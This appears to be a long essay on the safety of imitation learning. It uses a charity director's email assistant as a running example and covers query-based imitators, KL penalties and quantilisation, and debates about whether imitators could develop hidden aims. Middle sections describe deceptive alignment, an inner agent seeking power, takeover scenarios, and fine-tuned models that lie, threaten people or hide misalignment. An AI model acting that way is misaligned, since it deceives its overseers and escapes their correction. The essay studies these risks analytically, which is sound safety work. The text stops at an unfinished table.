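An imitator can accurately predict a demonstrator's recorded actions and still have learned the wrong lesson from them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, because the two occur together in the recordings. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn when to brake from what is on the road.

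In tests, this failure shows up when extra information improves an imitator's predictions but worsens its behaviour, so testers who look only at prediction error can miss it. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove about half as far, had 6.5 collisions on average against 3.4, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

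To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with many subsets of its inputs hidden. They then asked the demonstrator what to do in the states where these versions of the network disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. When no demonstrator was available, they ran the versions and compared their rewards. That requires a reward and an environment where the versions can be run safely.

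*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of the problem, in which an imitator learns to repeat its previous action. People rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so repetition predicts most recordings well. An assistant that had learned this would get most of the director's correspondence right, but would keep asking the hall for a booking after the trustees had cancelled.

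Robot builders still run into the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a small correction module to a large robot model without changing the large model. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the robot's. They prove that if the module receives the robot's intended action as an input, its task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which is too much to learn from a few takeovers. With that input removed and two hours of human data for training, the success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53%, better than a version of DAgger that learns from takeovers. Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard" of imitation learning, because each form has so far needed its own fix.

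### When an imitator learns from its own actions

A related mistake arises when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the recordings learns, correctly, that whichever box the demonstrator opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box half the time. If it picks box 1, it applies what it learned and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

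Similarly, suppose the food bank's director writes to the library only when the caretaker has phoned to say the hall is taken, and her records don't include the calls. An imitator that happens to write to the library may then act as if the hall were taken and tell the trustees that it is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their solution is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, which are evidence about what will happen next but not about the hidden facts that would have led the demonstrator to act that way. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the imitator observes afterwards. If the demonstrator chose the action, the updated probability of θ is proportional to

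P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the imitator chose the action itself, the middle term should be left out. The imitator then learns where the prize is from what it finds when it opens a box, but not from its own decision to open that box.

The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything that the demonstrator's choice depended on. Testing on recordings won't reveal the problem, because the demonstrator's actions in them are evidence about the world. Testers have to let the model act and check whether it becomes more confident about the world before observing anything new. In the box example, a model with this problem would always predict that it will find the prize, but would find it only half the time.

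### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger's theory assumes that the task can restart after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that many tasks can't. A driving agent can learn from crashing only if it gets a new car after each crash, and a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. They designed an imitator for a single run with no resets. It learns while acting and hands control to the demonstrator when it is unsure.

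The imitator starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight w(π). The list can be infinite as long as it is countable. After a history h, the posterior weight of each policy is

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(a_k | h_k)

where h_k is the history before step k, and the product covers only the steps k at which the demonstrator chose the action. A policy gains weight if it gave her choices high probability. The imitator's own actions have no effect on the weights, which avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

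Next, the imitator ranks the policies by weight and keeps a top set. A policy is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, between 0 and 1. The set contains at most 1/α policies, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any policy in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action herself.

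Suppose three policies remain for how the director books a room:

| Policy | Posterior weight | Church hall | Library | Community centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lowest | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

With α at 0.05, all three policies are in the top set. The assistant writes to the hall with probability 0.5, writes to the library with probability 0.1, and asks the director with probability 0.4. It never writes to the community centre on its own initiative, because two of the policies give zero probability to her doing so. With α at 0.2, policy C drops out of the set, and the probability that the assistant asks falls to 0.2.

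If the director's true policy is in the top set, the assistant can't take any action without asking more often than she would, because the lowest probability in the set is never above the true one. This holds even if another policy in the set is badly wrong, or belongs to a deceptive model that predicts well only until it has something to gain. When the assistant asks, the director may choose the same action, which adds to that action's total probability. If θ is the chance of asking, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the director were always in charge. In the table, if policy A is the true one, the hall gets an email with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 instead of 0.7.

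### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks less and less often. Let θ_t be the chance of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true policy. Then

E[∑ θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all future steps, so it can be finite only if the chance of asking tends towards zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stop asking.

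They also proved that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true policy's prior weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in a million, the probability is at least 99.9%. A smaller α makes it safer to trust the top set but allows many more questions.

A third theorem, on preserving unlikeliness, is the one most relevant to safety. It concerns any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator took every action, such as the charity losing all its money. Let p be the event's probability in that case. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains in the top set is at most

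t²s / [log(t²s/27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³

over the first t steps. This assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. As p approaches zero, so does the bound, however bad the event is. Earlier guarantees put a limit on how much a single mistake could cost, and Cohen and colleagues wanted one that would still hold if it could always be worse.

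However, the bound shrinks extremely slowly. With 10 possible actions, α at one in a million, a prior weight of one in a thousand and 100 steps, s is about 2.4 × 10²³ and t²s is about 2.4 × 10²⁷. The bound rules something out only when it falls below 1, which requires p to be less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). That is about e^(−1.34 billion), a decimal point followed by some 580 million zeros, which is smaller than the probability of any event that people worry about.

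An intermediate bound in the proof gives a much better result for short runs. Each step of a run multiplies the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1 + θ_t, which is never more than 2, so 100 steps multiply it by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the demonstrator would have a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ under the imitator. With these settings, the theorem gives a tighter bound than this cruder argument only after roughly 7 × 10²³ steps.

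The same reasoning suggests that the guarantee would be useful if the chance of asking stayed low on every path to the event. If it never rose above 1%, 100 steps would multiply the event's probability by at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so a one-in-a-million disaster would stay below three in a million. But the query theorem limits the chance of asking only on average, and an unlikely disaster may well follow an unusual path on which the policies disagreed a lot.

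### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small example, where it did far better than its bounds guarantee. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each request, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (531,441) possible policies. A client leaves if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without it.

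With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the researchers ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Requests arrive on only three steps in eight, so it asked a question on roughly 4% of requests. Taking the minimum across the top set also made the imitator cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the best-supported policy gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22, but another policy in the top set gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

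If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem on asking bounds the sum of cubed probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example. The large gap between that bound and 487 questions suggests that much of the weakness is in the proofs, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether better bounds are possible. But the example is also easy, because the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, every feature is independent of the others, and the same three requests recur.

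### From the theory to a working assistant

Realisability is harder to satisfy for a real person, because the theorems require the director's exact policy to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also made bad events unlikely, but they do not prove it. The designer must also set α well below the prior weight of the true policy without knowing which policy that is.

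One way to make the list broad enough is to include every program that runs in a reasonable time and give shorter programs more weight. A policy that takes 1,000 bits to write down then has a prior weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹, and a model of the director would surely take far more bits. Since α has to be smaller still, the limit on asking grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Watching the demonstrator first would help, because each action that rules out half of the remaining weight doubles the true policy's weight, so 1,000 such actions would make up for the low prior weight of a 1,000-bit program. But these actions wouldn't rule out policies that differ from hers only in rare situations, such as the first time someone asks the charity to change its bank details. No computer could search through all these programs anyway.

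Practical systems replace the list with something smaller. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a few trained imitators handed control to the demonstrator when they disagreed with one another. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a robot to decide when to request help. After 5,000 steps, it matched a method that relies on a person to watch constantly and step in, and it needed fewer demonstrations. These results show that asking for help can work well in the situations tested, but they don't guarantee that it will work when every trained model makes the same mistake.

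In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell tried to keep a guarantee without the Bayesian calculation. Their agent tries to avoid catastrophe almost as well as a mentor does. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 0.1% risk per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent assumes that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea for actions with lasting effects. The agent acts alone in states close to ones it has asked about before, and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

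Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, both the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking can approach zero over time. The agent no longer needs a prior over policies, but its designers still have to specify a class that includes the mentor's policy.

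In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) adapt the minimum over models to a setting closer to current language models. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. When s and R are both 1, the chance of each response is the lowest probability any model gives it, as in Cohen and colleagues' imitator, except that the algorithm abstains where the imitator would ask.

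For any kind of unsafe response, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models produce something unsafe once in a million responses and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000. Nobody has to know which models are safe, and none of them has to match a demonstrator exactly. But the system answers only when the models overlap in the responses they are likely to give. With ten attempts, it abstains about 3% of the time if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and about 99% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are so many ways to word a reply. An assistant built this way might be able to choose between three rooms, but it would have to hand most of the director's emails back to her unless its designers found a way to compare drafts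 by what they do instead of how they are worded.

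## Whether an imitator could develop aims of its own

Acting only when several models agree protects against a deceptive model, provided at least one of them is sound. But most imitators are a single neural network, and nobody chose the computations inside it. Even if the director's assistant has predicted her emails accurately for months, anyone judging its safety still has to ask whether the network could contain something with aims of its own that predicts her well now and would do something else later.

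Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators are very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people. So anyone who predicts the opposite needs to explain every step carefully, and Cohen and Hutter examine six attempts to do this. They restate all six in their own words, and not every original was meant as a forecast. Christiano, for example, thinks only that his argument might apply to the advanced systems people will build.

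Their conclusion covers only extinction that follows a takeover. An assistant could empty the food bank's account without coming anywhere near that.

### Why prediction might need a planner

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose which information to gather and which methods to try. The same could be true of an imitator. To predict how the director will answer an angry trustee, the network may have to decide whether to focus on his earlier letters, the trustee's mood that week or the state of the budget. If part of the network makes these choices to improve accuracy, that part is a small agent with a goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so this inner agent might try to take control of people to predict them better.

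In 2023, Yudkowsky made the related point that a system that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must have that ability somewhere inside it. His post from the same year, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the system may need more ability than the human has. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them, but a model that predicts the text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Similarly, the director can type the wrong date by accident, but a model needs enough information about her to predict that mistake. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Since predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, he would be surprised if networks trained to do it ended up thinking as people do.

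Readers disagreed about how much this establishes. One objected that the arguments concern the task the models are trained on, while the title makes a claim about what the models are. Another read the post as making the modest point that predicting text, like playing chess, keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. This point refutes the idea that a predictor must stop improving at the human level, but it doesn't show that the predictor will develop aims of its own.

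In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth explains why estimating the probability of the director's exact words can take far more computation than imitating her. A program that simulated her could produce a plausible email in a single run. But training scores the model on the probability it gave to the email she actually wrote. If the simulation would produce that exact email only once in a million runs, estimating its probability by simulation would take about a million runs or more. A network that estimates the probability with much less computation must use a cleverer method, and Wyeth thinks an inner optimiser could arise to do this.

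Wyeth therefore suspects that imitation with very large networks is "not safe by default", though it is unclear whether the optimiser would have long-term objectives beyond prediction. The difference in difficulty also disappears if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, because a single run then gives the answer. Wyeth takes this as a sign that there is some safe way to train imitators.

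### What the planner would know about its own actions

Cohen and Hutter don't deny that an imitator could contain a goal-directed part. They first note that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which gives an agent little reason to seek power. Their main reply concerns what that part would believe about the effects of its actions, since an agent needs some model of its actions' consequences to choose between them.

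They compare two such models. In Model N, the planner's actions affect only the calculation in progress. Attending to the trustee's letters changes the prediction and how accurate it turns out to be. In Model M, the planner's actions also change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both models can include detailed knowledge of people, because predicting people requires it, but only Model M includes a way for the planner's choices to affect them.

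Everything the planner has experienced fits Model N. Engineers design computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside the computer until it produces its output, and by then the planner's job is over. An unusual calculation could in principle affect the outside world by making the hardware misbehave, but the planner would have no reason to look for one unless it already believed Model M. If Model M is also much more complicated, a learner that prefers simple explanations is unlikely to arrive at it.

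One objection is that a planner that understands Earth well will know about computers, including the one it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent also has to work out what would follow from actions it doesn't take. To do this with a model of Earth, it has to find the right computer in the model and change that computer's state to match each option. The laws of physics don't specify how to connect options to the computer's state, so making this connection always adds complexity.

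This shows that Model M is more complicated, but the argument works only if it is much more complicated. A network trained on millions of pages about neural networks and data centres already has most of what Model M requires. The planner's experience may also be less limited than the argument assumes. With DAgger, the caretaker's reply to the assistant's email about Wednesday goes into the training data, so the data contain effects of the assistant's earlier outputs. Even then, a planner whose goal covers only the current prediction gains nothing by influencing later ones. The argument is therefore strongest when training is myopic, so that no prediction earns credit for making the next one easier.

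The answer to Yudkowsky's argument about means-end reasoning is different. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Something else has to carry the plan out. To predict how the director would find a free room, the network might work out that phoning the library would succeed. The result is numbers in memory that help the network predict her next action. The routine would be dangerous if it chose those numbers for their effect on the world, but predicting the director doesn't require that. It doesn't require perfect planning either, since human planning is, in Cohen and Hutter's words, "a bit lazy".

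### An agent that only approves

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a way for an inner agent to survive training and called it deceptive alignment. Applied to an imitator, the argument supposes that the network contains an agent with its own goal. The agent understands that it is running on a computer, that training changes its parameters when it predicts badly, and that it will later be deployed. It therefore predicts the demonstrator faithfully during training to keep its parameters and goal unchanged, then pursues the goal after deployment. Because the network would behave like an honest imitator during training, a low prediction error would not rule out such an agent.

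Hubinger and colleagues argued that deceptive alignment might happen, not that it was more likely than the alternative. Cohen and Hutter add that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, so the case for imitators has to be made separately. They also doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs that deceptive alignment requires. The network receives an input, produces probabilities and stops. An inner agent can be useful during that computation without believing in a world that continues after the next update to its parameters. It also doesn't need a view about which future network counts as itself, and existing planning programs work without one. Without these beliefs, an agent has no reason to protect its parameters for later.

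Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training would replace the agent. To predict well, the network must have a part that works out what the demonstrator would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the agent's only useful job is to make sure the subimitator runs and to let its answer through. They argue that a fixed "yes" would work just as well and be simpler, and that the agent's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions to the demonstrator's habits.

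The strength of this pressure depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose the subimitator gives probability p to what the demonstrator actually did. The agent lets this answer through with probability g, and otherwise substitutes something she would never do. The network then gives her action a probability of gp, and the logarithmic loss is

−log(gp) = −log g − log p

If an internal signal z controls g through a logistic function, the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − g). Training therefore pushes z towards approval with a strength of 0.1 when g = 0.9, but only a millionth when g = 0.999999. In this simple model, training quickly corrects an agent that sometimes interferes but has almost no direct effect on one that always approves.

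Cohen and Hutter expect the updates to change the agent even when it approves, because with only one viable choice it cannot steer them. That is plausible if the agent's parameters also affect the output in other ways. If they act only through z, removing the agent depends on the pressure to simplify the network or put its parameters to better use. Many training methods shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would tend to gradually remove anything more complex than a fixed "yes".

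The agent and the subimitator could also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists on recordings. If its developers then train it only on pictures, its skill with recordings will fade. Cohen and Hutter expect an agent's unused ability to decide against imitation to fade in the same way, but they say the argument isn't conclusive because it depends on how future networks are built.

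### A deceiver among the explanations

Christiano's 2016 argument applies most directly to an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data. The predictor weights these programs by the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains this rule.

Some short programs might describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might guess that predictors elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior, and decide to influence those predictors. They could simulate many worlds and broadcast what someone in each world would observe. One broadcast might match every email the director has sent so far, then depart from her behaviour when the change would give the beings some influence over Earth. A predictor that gave this explanation significant weight would sometimes output the altered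 email.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to select Earth from all the worlds worth influencing, and the director's outbox from all the places on Earth. One could instead assume that the data come from an important and exploitable world, and then specify which world and where in it. This explanation requires the same selection but leaves out the beings, so Cohen and Hutter consider it much simpler. If describing the beings takes 20 extra bits, the explanation that includes them gets about a millionth of the weight. Cohen and Hutter also point out that if deceptive beings were the simpler explanation, people should believe the same about their own lives.

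Wyeth was once a sceptic too, but took the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The idealised predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer in the world it predicts. Nothing built into it rules out data from the inside of a star, so it needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot or a brain. Beings who care only about influencing decision-makers would already have narrowed the possibilities to such places. The dispute is then about whether it takes fewer bits to describe a universe that evolves such beings or to describe the relevant kind of place directly.

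Wyeth leaves this open but lists many conditions the beings must meet. Their universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and allow enormous amounts of computing, and they have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Their explanation also becomes less likely the longer they don't interfere. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and notes that any real machine could only approximate it. For the director's assistant, this is the most remote of the six worries, because training a neural network doesn't involve comparing whole universes as possible explanations.

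### Beyond the demonstrator's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, points out that a good imitator of human decisions will probably learn an approximate version of the planning behind them. The director looks a year or two ahead and stops when a result is good enough. A network might learn how she plans without learning these limits. It would then plan over an unlimited horizon, and an agent that does so has the most to gain from power. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. The network's mistakes might be harmless, and designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

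Cohen and Hutter reconstruct this as a claim that "do it optimally" is simpler than "do it as a human would", so a learner will adopt it wherever both fit. They answer that the learner has to fit all of its data. The director's records are full of half-finished searches and adequate compromises, so a model that treated her as human in most situations and as a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that treated her as human in all of them. If the wrong explanation is only a small change away from the right one, training should make that change.

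This works for limits that show up in the records. But a planner with a two-year horizon and one that plans ahead without limit may book the same room for Tuesday, and then training can't distinguish them. No human has ever planned by first taking over the world as a precaution, as Cohen and Hutter would say, but no human has had a realistic chance to do so.

After Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett made the same objection to its main argument. Barnett argued that no one has ever been able to control all of humanity, so there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could. Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually and want further gains less as they acquire more, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett thought the gradual pace reflected what people can do more than what they want. Barnett would be surprised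 if fewer than a tenth of people wanted to get $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and keep it.

Barnett nevertheless agreed that imitators are probably safe because they are unlikely to have godlike powers, but thought this weakness was a poor guarantee of safety in the long run. Both were fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want humanity to die out. Their exchange therefore casts more doubt on the claim that an imitator wouldn't seize control than on the claim that it wouldn't then cause extinction.

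Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want extinction or mass death, and someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models. But a model that imitates people in general will also imitate a few people who want mass death. If one person in 100,000 would use great power to kill, so would about ten of a million copies sampled from the whole population. That proportion is no higher than among people. The other copies might restrain these ten, unless one of the ten gained a decisive advantage first.

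The last of the six arguments comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considered it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In the story, a model comes to treat its own recent output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues it as expected, with the AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter reply that people wrote the training data, so a model has no reason to interpret its output this way unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. Even then, a human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of one would describe a plan that works only in fiction.

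The second part of this reply assumes that the imitator is no more capable than a human author. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes this assumption for models that learn from almost everything people have written and can also use fast search. The first part is easier to check against the behaviour of language models.

### The assistant as a character

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, in which it worried about revealing a secret goal. The model continued the reasoning by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think it extremely implausible that the later stages of training would have encouraged that particular goal, and more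 likely that the model was drawing on fictional AIs in its training text. A prompt had to lead it there, as Cohen and Hutter would expect. But developers routinely tell their models that they are AIs, which makes stories about AIs relevant from the start.

Marks and colleagues propose a general account of such behaviour. A base model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters as it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give the response in that example.

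This would explain emergent misalignment, a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then began to behave badly in response to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the flawed code was presented as educational.

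Bayes' rule shows how a narrow lesson could have such a broad effect. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would slip a flaw into code without being asked in 1% of tasks, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, three examples raise them to 12.5 to 1. The malicious character also lies and threatens people, so the model begins doing those things too. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters will provide it, so the example is no evidence either way. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code, the same training no longer produced broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but here it has a similar effect.

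Evidence from inside the models supports this account. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, looked for patterns of activity that became stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The most influential pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to four models whose weights are public. Amplifying a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such patterns in misaligned models brought them back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

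A search like this finds text that resembles the patterns, but it can't prove that the text produced them. A more direct test is to change the text and train again. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 by adding extra descriptions of AIs behaving badly or well to the training data, and the finished assistants behaved worse or better accordingly.

Percentages in these studies also depend on the scoring rule. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) uses another language model to score answers, and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. It leaves refusals out of the total, so if a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gives 12 misaligned answers, its reported rate is 20%, not 12%.

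### Whether there is one consistent character

Other experiments suggest that harmful fine-tuning does more than replace one character with another. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad behaviour, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They then tested how harmful the models were and how they described themselves. Some were harmful and described themselves as misaligned. Others were just as clearly harmful but identified as aligned AI systems, so an assessor who only asked them about their values would get a reassuring answer.

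Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that a model's ability to keep characters distinct breaks down after harmful fine-tuning. Across four model families, the fine-tuned models gave more all-or-nothing answers and were less consistent when answering the same question as the same character. In Qwen3-235B, internal activity also varied less across characters than in the original model or in one fine-tuned on harmless data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to any explanation of such results that treats models as people, and looks for the cause in how the base model represents the training data.

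Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account covers. The Assistant may be the only thing in the system with goals, while the network around it works like a simulation engine that has none. Or the network may have aims of its own and play the Assistant as a means to them, which would resemble the hidden agent that Hubinger and colleagues described. Current methods may be biased towards the first possibility, because researchers could find it easier to recognise patterns carried over from human text than ones the network developed later. The fine-tuning experiments can't distinguish between the two, since an agent that let every prediction through unchanged would have no effect on the model's answers.

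### From language models to pure imitators

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that developers train all leading language models on rewards as well as text. The misbehaviour in these experiments therefore can't be attributed to imitation alone. A model that schemes to finish a task, for example, may have learned to do so from rewards.

Emergent misalignment is more closely connected to imitation. In the insecure-code experiments, models were fine-tuned to reproduce recorded responses, which is behavioural cloning with a bad demonstrator. Some of the characters involved also seem to come from the predictive stage. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It was already present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful,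 professional people. A pure imitator of human text could therefore have much the same range of characters, including villains.

An imitator trained from scratch on one trustworthy person would have no such range to draw on, but a few years of one person's email wouldn't be enough to teach it to write, so the director's assistant would more likely be a language model fine-tuned on her correspondence. Suppose she has sometimes overstated in grant applications how many meals the food bank serves. The assistant might learn that she rounds up for funders, or it might learn to write as a dishonest person. Both lessons fit the applications equally well, so an assessor would have to test the assistant on something quite different, such as telling the trustees about a mistake in the accounts, to find out which it had learned.

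## Adding reward training to an imitator

An assistant that only imitates the director will book rooms about as well as she does. Developers who want it to do better usually start with an imitator, train it on rewards, and penalise it for behaving too differently from the original imitator. They hope to keep the director's caution while improving on her results. Whether this works depends on how the penalty measures that difference, and on what the original imitator predicts in situations the director never faced.

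### What the penalty does

Suppose the imitator writes to the church hall with probability 0.7 and to the library with probability 0.3, as the director does. To save money, the developers give it a reward of 1 for choosing the library and 0 for choosing the hall. Reward training alone would push the library's probability towards 1. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

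E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = ∑ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here R is the reward, π₀ is the imitator (also called the base policy), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by e^(R/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. The library's probability rises to 54% if β is 1, and to 98% if β is 0.2. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence from the imitator near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

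If an agent has any chance of taking an action that the imitator would never take, its divergence from the imitator is infinite. Other measures of distance lack this property, including total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues consider in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 can move 1% of its probability to whatever earns the most reward, even if the imitator perfectly copies a demonstrator who would never do it.

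### A disaster with a probability of one in a billion

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different limit, quantilisation, in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised in advance. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. One way to build a quantiliser is to draw many plans from the imitator, score them, and choose one of the best 0.1% at random. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator.

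Suppose that, while booking a room, the imitator has a one-in-a-billion chance of handing the charity's savings to a fraudster. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 can multiply that chance by at most 1,000, so it stays at or below one in a million, no matter how highly the plan scores.

A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee. Let p be the disaster's probability under the imitator and a its probability under the agent. The cheapest way to raise it from p to a is to leave everything else in proportion, which costs

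KL = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With p at one in a billion and a at one half, the first term is ½ × log(500,000,000), or 10.02, and the second is ½ × log(½), or −0.35. The total is 9.67 nats, so a budget of 10 nats permits a probability slightly above one half. The increase can be this large because the divergence averages its logarithm, and the logarithm of 500 million is only about 20.

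| Limit on the agent | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
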